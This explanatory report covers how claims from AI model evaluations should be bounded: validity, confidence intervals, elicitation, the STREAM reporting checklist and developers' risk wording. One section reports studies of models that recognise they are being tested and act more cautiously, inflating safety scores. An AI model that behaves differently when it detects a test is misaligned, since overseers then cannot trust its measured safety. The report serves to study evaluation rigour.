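# Reporting standards for AI model evaluations: limits of claims, confidence, composite scores and certification language

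## What a test result can support

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model's capabilities, its behaviour or the safeguards around it. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, scores the answers and reports a number. Developers run such tests before they release a model and publish the results in a model report (also known as a system card or model card). Government institutes and independent organisations also run tests. Most people never see the number, only a claim based on it, such as that the model reasons at graduate level or poses little risk of misuse. Reporting standards are conventions meant to limit such claims to what the test can support.

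A claim based on a test result can have legal consequences. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) among the indicators for classifying a model as a systemic risk. Developers of high-risk models have considerably more obligations.

### From a score to a release decision

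Suppose an evaluator gives one version of a model 48 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, and the model scores 47%. Four statements might follow:

1. This version of the model, under these settings, scored 47% on these 48 questions.
2. The model can troubleshoot virology experiments.
3. The model would make it easier for an untrained person to produce a dangerous virus.
4. With its safeguards in place, the model is safe to release.

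The first statement reports a measurement, and a complete record is enough to support it. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider, the code and every relevant setting. Even so, outsiders can be unable to check the measurement. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest scores that Anthropic reported for its two models, because some depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public. Simula adds that this is common across the industry.

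The second statement is about an ability, which goes beyond the 48 questions. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly (such as accuracy on a given kind of exam question), from a construct, which no one can measure directly (such as reasoning). Their example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model answers such multiple-choice questions well if the items cover the subject (content validity) and the result holds under other conditions (external validity). To claim that the model answers scientific questions in general, an evaluator also has to show that GPQA scores predict results on an accepted standard, such as real graduate exams (criterion validity).

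A claim of general reasoning ability also needs construct validity, which means the test must measure all of reasoning and nothing else. Scores should rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests, and should not merely track memory or subject knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues found that neither of these had been established for GPQA. They add consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the score. In general, they say, a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the evaluator measured. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

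The virology test shows how construct validity can fail. A model might answer written questions by recalling published protocols and still be unable to help someone with a contaminated culture that no textbook describes. Difficulty labels can mislead in a similar way. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an analysis of 22 leading models in which the difficulty ratings given by GPQA's question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The label "graduate-level" may therefore describe only how hard a question is for people. Cronbach and Meehl's remedy was to define a construct by its place in a web of related constructs and measurements. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends this approach for AI but concedes that such a web is hard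 to build for something as complex as reasoning.

To support the third statement, the evaluator needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how, and a comparison with what people could do without the model. If an internet search would help the same untrained person just as much, the model adds little risk even if its score is high. Uplift studies make this comparison by measuring how much better people do with a model's help than with the resources they already had.

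The fourth statement involves the safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, observes that a result obtained before the developer applies a safeguard describes the model, while a result obtained afterward describes a system of model, filters and monitoring. A reader who sees only the later result may credit the model with safety that comes from the filters. Some risk remains either way, and somebody has to decide how much to accept. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the same claim and evaluation can justify "go" in one setting and "no-go" in another, so a score alone cannot support the fourth statement.

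The claim ceiling of a report is the strongest of these statements that its evidence supports. For the 47% score alone, that is the first. The term has no established use in this sense. The nearest is the "evidential ceiling" in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. That is a statistical quantity, whereas a claim ceiling also depends on validity, threat models and safeguards. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies a similar idea in a ledger that lists, for each kind of result, the conclusions it allows and an inference it does not allow. *Validating Claims About AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025) simplifies the exercise for policymakers to asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

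### Small tests and wide intervals

Had the evaluator drawn a different 48 questions from the same pool, the score would have come out somewhat differently. The standard error measures how much scores vary for this reason. For a proportion *p* of correct answers on *n* items it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.47 and *n* = 48, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53/48), or about 0.072. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 percentage points, on either side of the score, from about 33% to 61%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the model's true accuracy on the whole pool. Another model that scored 60% on a different 48 questions might be better, or might have been given easier questions. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving the interval's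 width takes four times as many questions.

This is textbook statistics, and Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urged AI evaluators to adopt it. Current guidance also requires evaluators to state which accuracy the interval is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on exactly these questions, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval of 33% to 61% is for generalised accuracy. It would be too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and the only error comes from the model's inconsistency between runs. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so an evaluator who reports "model A beats model B" has to specify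 which accuracy they mean. Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which narrows the interval for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions.

### When the model never fails

Safety tests often end with no failures. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator had proved the model perfect, so a different calculation is necessary. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, this upper limit is about 1%, a rate at which a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower. Smaller tests give higher upper limits. Zhu and Chang had no failures among 20 simulated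 components and reported an upper bound of 13.9%.

The rarer a failure is, the more likely a test is to miss it. Kaur calculates that a model which fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or 299 if the model fails once in a hundred.

All of these figures assume independent trials. But test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The standard correction, which Kaur gives, is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family of prompts and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound roughly doubles, to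 1.9%. Evaluators also have to say what they counted. In the model report for Claude 2, Anthropic stated that the model gave a harmful response on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from this, even though users receive individual responses.

Projecting from 300 trials to a million uses also requires assuming that the test resembles actual use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same projection by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, and states that this requires independent queries under fixed conditions. Without some link between the two settings, a test with no failures places no limit on failures in use, since they may all occur on requests that the test never included.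 Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, those queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send.

### Confidence intervals and confidence levels

A confidence interval covers only the sources of error that went into its calculation, usually the luck of the draw. With 10,000 multiple-choice questions the evaluator of the virology test could shrink the interval to one percentage point either way and still have no idea whether the model helps anyone in a laboratory. A statement about that kind of doubt is a confidence level: a judgement, in words or on a scale, of how well the evidence supports a conclusion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026)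 contains an example. Its rubric rates the construct validity of a study as reasonable, as a reason to proceed with caution, or as insufficient, and only a study with the top rating permits interpretation "with moderate confidence". No formula produces that rating, and no number of extra test items would raise it. (Textbooks also call the 95% a "confidence level"; keeping the term for the judgement avoids a muddle.)

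### Elicitation and the weakness of a negative result

A model's score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out its full ability. The effect of elicitation can be much larger than any sampling error. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives two cases. On one set of Meta's tests for cyberattack skills, better elicitation raised the score from 5% to 100%. The model still turned out to have no dangerous skills, but Meta was wrong to argue that its tests had ruled them out. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts.

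Failing to find a capability is weaker evidence than finding one. If a model completes a dangerous task and the evaluator can reproduce the result, the model can do it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt, too few attempts or poor tools. Samadi reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later techniques may draw out more. Any rule-out threshold, a score below which evaluators treat a dangerous capability as absent, has the same weakness.

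The asymmetry applies to whether a model can do something at all, but a clean result can be strong evidence about how often it does so. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts. On Kaur's figures, a run with no failures cuts the odds of a 1% failure rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are a hundred times lower (0.01% and 0.005%), the same result shifts the odds by less than 3%.

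Evaluators can also strengthen a negative result by trying their method on a model they know has the ability. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team of expert testers would succeed against 90% of models with a dangerous capability and, through false alarms, against 10% of models without it. One failed attempt by that team then cuts the odds that a model has the capability by a factor of nine. Kaur finds that developers often build reference models with a known capability but almost never report how often their method succeeds on them. Without that rate, readers cannot tell how much weight to give a failed attempt.

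### Changes to the system after the test

A score applies to one configuration of a model at one time. The company that serves the model may later compress it to save computing power, reduce the amount of text it can take in, or change the filters around it, without changing the product's name. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and that averages alone may not reveal the difference.

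Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much a test result can depend on the configuration. When safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In the API, which most evaluators used, a flagged prompt produced a refusal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators had to decide whether to count refusals as failures, retry on the older model, or search the logs for answers that Fable 5 had not written. Each choice measures a different system. If Anthropic then adjusted its filters, a score for the combined system would describe a system that users could no longer get.

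### Models that recognise a test

AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. If a model behaves more cautiously when it detects a test, its safety scores will overstate how safely it behaves in use.

Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also found more refusals when models remarked on a test, but treats the link as a correlation that varies from prompt to prompt. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness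 Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than one percentage point, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found the remarks had little effect. The experiments that altered internal representations are the best evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour, but they do not give a typical size for the change, so evaluators have no standard correction to apply to a score.

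Counting a model's remarks about being tested does not settle the matter either, since a model may detect a test and write nothing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones with at least moderate accuracy in all six models studied. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any such remarks beside the results and discuss how they affect validity. One outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often.

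## The STREAM checklist, applied to three model reports

Readers can compare a claim with its evidence only if the developer publishes the evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2025), a checklist published by eight researchers in August 2025, lists the details a model report needs to make that comparison possible. STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The three lead authors started from an older checklist by their co-author Luca Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

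The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that might help someone make a weapon. It is not meant to be sufficient for uplift studies or for red-teaming, in which testers attack the model. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the report has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, what a score could show, a sample question and answer |
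| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions, origin of the answer key, how people or models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Performance | 3 | Summary statistics, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | Human scores and who the people were, or why there are none and what to compare with instead |
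| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, evidence that would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

A reviewer scores the model report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. To earn half a point, the report must include everything on a list of minimum details. To earn a full point, it must also include most or all of a longer list. The reviewer considers only what is in the report, so a company gets no credit for human scores it leaves out, even if anyone could look them up in the benchmark's original paper.

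The points measure how well a developer describes its tests. A report could earn all of them while describing a very poor test or a dangerous model, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. They suggest a chart with a coloured cell for every criterion and every test rather than a total score. With a total, a developer could make up for a missing falsification condition by stating the number of questions. McCaslin and colleagues also consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full marks on any criterion.

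### Thresholds for ruling a capability in or out

Readers can't interpret a score of 47% unless the evaluators say what a high or low score would show. A report earns half a point if it states whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. It earns a full point if it also gives the score ranges, justifies them, and discloses whether the evaluators chose them before or after running the test.

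A rule-out threshold makes sense when the test is easier than the real task, because a model that fails the test will presumably fail the real task. A rule-in threshold, a score above which evaluators treat the capability as present, needs a test at least as hard as the real task. Some tests support neither threshold and offer only suggestive evidence.

STREAM illustrates this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The evaluators set a threshold of 60%, the average score of novices (undergraduates in science and engineering), and register it with an outside party in advance. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so they use 60% as a rule-out threshold and treat a lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. The example has no rule-in threshold, because a score of 60% or more is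 only minor evidence that the model has the skill and leads to further testing.

The invented evaluators say their main doubt is that about 30% of the questions concern techniques most attackers would not use. Suppose a model gets 75% of the relevant questions right but only 20% of the others, about what it might get by guessing. Its overall score is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 20, or 58.5%, and the evaluators rule the capability out even though the model scored well above 60% on the relevant questions. Readers can spot this problem only because the example discloses the mix of questions.

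### What the sample interval covers

Another STREAM example reports a result for an invented model, Apex 2.7. Over 10 runs of the full test, the model scored 47.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The example does not include the method for calculating the interval, but the other figures nearly reproduce it. Dividing 8.2 by √10 gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean gives 42.2% to 52.4%.

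So the interval describes how far the average might move if the evaluators ran the same questions another ten times. It leaves out the choice of questions. The test in STREAM's examples has 48 of them, and a score of 47% on 48 questions has an interval of roughly 33% to 61% once the choice of questions counts, as calculated earlier. (Partial credit would narrow this somewhat.)

The difference could decide whether the model passes a threshold. STREAM's examples describe more than one invented test, but suppose the 60% threshold applied to this one. The model would be clearly below it with the narrow interval but might not be with the wide one. The model's best single run scored 68.8%. With additional scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task), the average rises to 52.6%. With scaffolding, a larger computing budget and the best of five attempts, it reaches 63.7%, although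 picking the best attempt requires an answer key that an attacker would not have. Some of these figures would support a rule-out and others would not, but the criterion on thresholds does not require evaluators to say which figure the threshold applies to.

The criterion on uncertainty is similarly loose. A report earns half a point for giving any suitable measure of uncertainty, including the confidence level if the measure is a confidence interval, and a full point if it also gives the number of runs. Evaluators choose the method and need not say which source of variation it covers. The stated number of runs can also be inconsistent with the interval. A table in STREAM gives the same interval of 42.1% to 52.5% beside the words "Mean of 5 runs", although five runs with that standard deviation would give about 40% to 54%.

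### What would have changed the conclusion

A developer's overall conclusion usually draws on several tests, so a threshold for each test is not enough. STREAM also requires the report to state what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. If the developer decided that a model falls below a risk level, it has to say which combination of results would have put the model above it. For a full point, the report must also state whether the developer pre-registered these conditions, that is, published them or gave them to a credible third party before it had the results. The purpose is to stop developers from changing the conditions after a worrying score.

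In STREAM's example, the developer sends its conditions to the British and American government institutes. It will raise the model's risk tier if at least three of these five things happen:

1. The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
2. It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
3. Red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
4. Internal testers find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
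5. More than half of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stronger safeguards.

Because the rule is written down, readers can criticize it. A model could improve novices' performance by 60 points, meet one other condition, and stay in the lower tier. An outside expert might well object to that, but would not know about it if the developer had reported only its conclusion.

However, a developer can get full marks without pre-registering anything, as long as the report says so. It can also get full marks with a threshold chosen after the scores came in, provided that it admits this. McCaslin and colleagues clearly prefer that evaluators commit in advance, but they award the points for disclosing the order of events. They also let a developer change its interpretation later if new factors emerge, as long as it acknowledges the change.

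Three more criteria concern how the developer reached its conclusion and how long it might hold. The developer has to state how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before release, because developers have sometimes allowed only hours or days. In the example, testing ends on 23 December, discussion of the results runs from 1 to 15 January, and the model is released on 25 January. The developer also has to report notable disagreements or state that there were none. In the example, three of the eight team members dissent, and one of them thinks the red-teaming was too weak to predict what a well-resourced attacker could do. An outside panel backs the majority by two to one, and the company keeps its classification but brings forward the next round of tests.

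Finally, the report has to predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use the model. If the developer will publish the model's weights, the forecast must cover 12 to 24 months. The developer in the example expects scores on most tasks to rise by a factor of about 1.3 within three or four months. Applying that factor to the 47.3% average gives 61.5%, which is over the 60% threshold, so a rule-out may need an expiry date.

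### Three reports from spring 2025

Two months after STREAM appeared, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the checklist. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. They note that some other companies had published no report for their flagship models or had said too little about their ChemBio tests to compare.

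For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately compared the text with every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle differences, by majority vote in a few cases, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Because time was short, only one analyst did the first assessment of the Gemini report.

Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, since a test normally has either human or automated graders and either does or doesn't have a human baseline. This reduces the count to 23. Together, the three reports satisfied 16 of the 23 at least partly, and eight of those fully, counting the best score on each criterion across all their tests. No single report did that well. The o3 report partly or fully satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, and eight of 22 for one with long written answers. The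 best result for a single test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and five of 19 in the Gemini report.

Reed and colleagues take the gap between 16 and these figures as a sign that the reports could easily be improved, since each company could copy what another already does. For example, all three reports used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote about problems in laboratory experiments. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it was also the only one to leave out human scores.

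Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with people. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's six results. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The added baseline is flawed, however, because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

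No report met the other seven criteria, even partly, for any test. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete falsification conditions. By STREAM's own rule, then, none of the three gave outsiders enough to scrutinise the tests independently. OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Neither told readers how a different combination of results would have changed the verdict. (Whether the developers' conclusions followed from the scores they did publish is a separate question.)

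One of Anthropic's tests was particularly hard to interpret without sample questions. It had 33 private questions on biological weapons and the steps of making them. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a general answer would receive credit.

### A tie that depended on the format

The o3 report has the clearest example of a missing detail that changed what a score seemed to show. o3 scored 59% on the virology test, the same as OpenAI's earlier model o1, so a reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

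OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer and no others. When SecureBio used the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that better models may no longer have been able to score higher on the easier format.

OpenAI did say it used the single-answer format, and it could not have cited SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. It also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole change. Still, the strongest claim the original result could support was that the two models tied on this version of the test. For another benchmark in the same report, OpenAI clearly explained that it had turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

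### Objections to grading the report

Because the checklist rewards detailed reporting, a company could describe a bad test at length and outscore a rival that ran a better test but wrote only two paragraphs about it. McCaslin and colleagues accept this limitation, since their aim is to give outside experts enough information to recognise a bad test. They tried to prevent empty compliance by replacing vague prompts with specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

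Several STREAM criteria award full marks for explaining why the evaluators skipped something. A report can have no human baseline, no check of its automated grader against people and no results under alternative conditions, and still earn every point if it gives adequate reasons. Those reasons may be good, such as STREAM's example of export controls that would make recruiting experts legally complicated. But a report with thin evidence can still get a high mark, so someone competent has to read it.

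Another objection is that full disclosure could help attackers. STREAM allows evaluators to redact. Its sample question blanks out the pathogen and about a thousand words of the model's answer, but readers can still see that the question demands a detailed laboratory protocol. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) also recommends publishing one example question with the hazardous details redacted. Developers also worry that published questions will end up in the training data of later models, but publishing a single question poses far less risk than publishing a whole benchmark.

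If redaction is not enough, the developer can show the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them publicly. STREAM does not penalise the omission if this is done. This protects the information, but the public has to trust whoever saw it, so the content of the attestation matters. SecureBio states in its own assessments whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, and does not let developers redact unfavourable findings. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who needs to know about weaknesses to fix them.

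The last objection is that two reviewers might mark the same report differently. To limit this, McCaslin and colleagues had five people mark two model reports with a late draft of the checklist, then clarified its wording. Reed and colleagues still found that some subjective judgement was unavoidable. They explain how they settled disagreements but not how often their analysts agreed, a figure STREAM requires when people grade a test. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, and a group with no part in it might reach different marks, especially on the line between partly and fully satisfied. The finding that sample questions were missing is much less a matter of opinion.

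### Later guidance from governments

McCaslin and colleagues expected to update STREAM as evaluation methods matured. They do not appear to have published a second version, and no major developer seems to have announced that it follows the first. Even SecureBio, where two of STREAM's authors work, bases its published principles on a different standard, AEF-1. That standard covers the independence of outside evaluators as well as their reporting.

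In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released broader draft guidance known as AI 800-2. It covers automated benchmarks on any subject, from the choice of benchmark to the final report. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, and adoption is voluntary. NIST took comments until 31 March. In early December 2026 it listed no final version, but it had opened a separate draft on uplift studies for comment until February 2027.

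AI 800-2 is more precise than STREAM about uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how the draft separates variation between runs from variation due to the choice of questions. STREAM's sample interval covers only variation between runs, whereas ISED recommends intervals that cover variation due to the choice of questions.

The Princeton researchers want evaluators to also report how much results vary on each question. In more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 models, they found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability. Two models can have the same average score while one always fails the same questions and the other fails different ones each time. A user can work around the first model's weaknesses but can't predict the second's. STREAM's mean and standard deviation would not reliably distinguish the two.

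AI 800-2 also has a practice on "qualified claims". The Princeton comment suggests that evaluators should not present a single run as proof of reliable capability, and should say whether a person will check the model's work. A model that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

The July 2026 guidance from the international network NAAIMES builds on AI 800-2 but excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover thresholds or falsification conditions. It recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, and its glossary calls pre-registration best practice. Under its definition, which is more demanding than STREAM's, evaluators should write, review and approve the planned experiments and even draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing.

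The network also addresses a problem that STREAM's criteria miss. Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model does well, and if they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score may be too high. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The evaluators in STREAM's model answer on elicitation come close to making it. They retry low-scoring questions with reworded prompts, and the example doesn't mention separate questions for the final score.

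As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and only 20–30% for the final score. On a 48-question test, that would leave about 12 questions for the final score, and a score of 47% on 12 questions has an interval of 28 percentage points either way. But NAAIMES describes the split as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the set used for adjustments usually matters more. An evaluator who adjusted prompts on ten questions and kept 38 for the final score would have an interval of about 16 points either way, compared with 14 for the full test.

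## From scores to risk classifications in developers' own reports

Developers usually state their overall conclusion about a dangerous capability as a classification. A company publishes a policy in which it defines capability thresholds and commits to stronger safeguards for any model above them. After testing a model, the company's staff have to decide from many scores whether the model is above or below the threshold.

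The thresholds describe harm in the world. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. No ordinary benchmark measures that. Staff pick tests of skills that they think novices lack, decide what score on each would be worrying, and judge what the results mean together. The wording they then choose sets the strength of the claim:

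| Wording | What the developer claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Has reached" | The model has the capability | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, cybersecurity |
| "Is treated as having reached" | The model gets the safeguards for that level, whether or not it has the capability | GPT-5.6, biology and chemistry |
| "Cannot be ruled out" | The evidence does not show that the capability is absent | Claude Opus 4, weapons |
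| "Does not reach" | The model lacks the capability | GPT-5.6, AI self-improvement |

A developer that treats a model as having reached a capability threshold is announcing a decision about safeguards, which may be sensible even if the model turns out to lack the capability. A developer that says the capability "cannot be ruled out" is describing its evidence, and this uncertainty is often the reason for that decision. The claim that a model "does not reach" the threshold needs the most support, because negative results are weak evidence that a capability is absent.

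### Three tests out of four

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and states that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. The introduction uses the word "treating" for both High ratings, but the claims differ in the detailed sections, where OpenAI writes that Terra and Luna "do reach our High threshold" in cybersecurity and that the models should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology.

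The biological rating starts from a hypothesis. OpenAI thinks that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that scientists acquire by doing experiments. It used four sets of questions to test this, each with an "indicative threshold" based on experts' scores:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
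| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% (about the 80th percentile of experts) | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% (80th percentile) | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 84.1% (Terra) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.0% (Sol) |

OpenAI based the High rating on three of the four results being above the threshold. It cautions that two of the three tests may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and that laboratory uplift studies may change the conclusion.

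The tacit knowledge result is the weakest of the three. A score of 84.1% on 60 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 93% by the formula given earlier, and that range includes the threshold. The score also counts every refusal as a correct answer. Without this test, the count would be two out of four. OpenAI does not state how many it requires, unlike the developer in STREAM's example. OpenAI also derived the threshold for unpublished protocols from only 12 experts, so the 80th percentile depends on the best two or three of them.

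A High rating concerns whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory with the model's help, and even four results out of four would not show that. SecureBio tested Sol separately and concluded that it could provide substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computational experience. Those people aren't novices, so this finding doesn't show it either, and "precautionarily" accurately describes what OpenAI knows.

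### What supports "does not reach"

OpenAI's highest risk level is Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. To test for this, OpenAI gave Sol a large computing budget and access to widely used software, including browsers. Sol ran research campaigns lasting several days and found credible flaws. In some cases it gained partial control of the target program, but it never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below Critical, and rated Terra and Luna below Critical because they are weaker on related tests.

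A reader can follow this reasoning and see that a working exploit of critical severity would have counted against it. The conclusion still depends on elicitation, and OpenAI limits the result to "standard configurations".

The negative finding on AI self-improvement is harder to check. OpenAI reports these results:

- **Debugging:** Sol and Terra did meaningfully better than earlier models on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, but solved only some of those that had taken researchers hours or days.
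- **Low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware:** Sol performed strongly.
- **Training a small language model faster:** Sol and Terra improved substantially on GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that this does not demonstrate an ability to run training at the largest scale.
- **Improving an existing model in five hours:** Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies.

A fifth test used 72 data science problems. For several of these tests, OpenAI explains what the models still can't do. But it quotes a definition of High only for cybersecurity, not for self-improvement, and in discussing the results it doesn't say what score would have put a model at High. Readers therefore can't tell whether Sol missed the threshold narrowly or by a lot. OpenAI had also just replaced some older tests, because one was becoming saturated and another contained unsolvable problems, so the results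 are hard to compare with earlier reports.

OpenAI also cites a judgement by the evaluation organisation METR that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but a model could speed up research a great deal without fully automating it. The strongest claim the evidence supports is that the tests gave OpenAI no reason to rate the models High, which is weaker than OpenAI's wording.

### Anthropic's wording since Claude Opus 4

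In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 added tighter security against theft of the model and measures to stop people from using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated these protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 had done so. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with weaker protections, having ruled out that this model had crossed the threshold.

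Anthropic has since revised its policy. The version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

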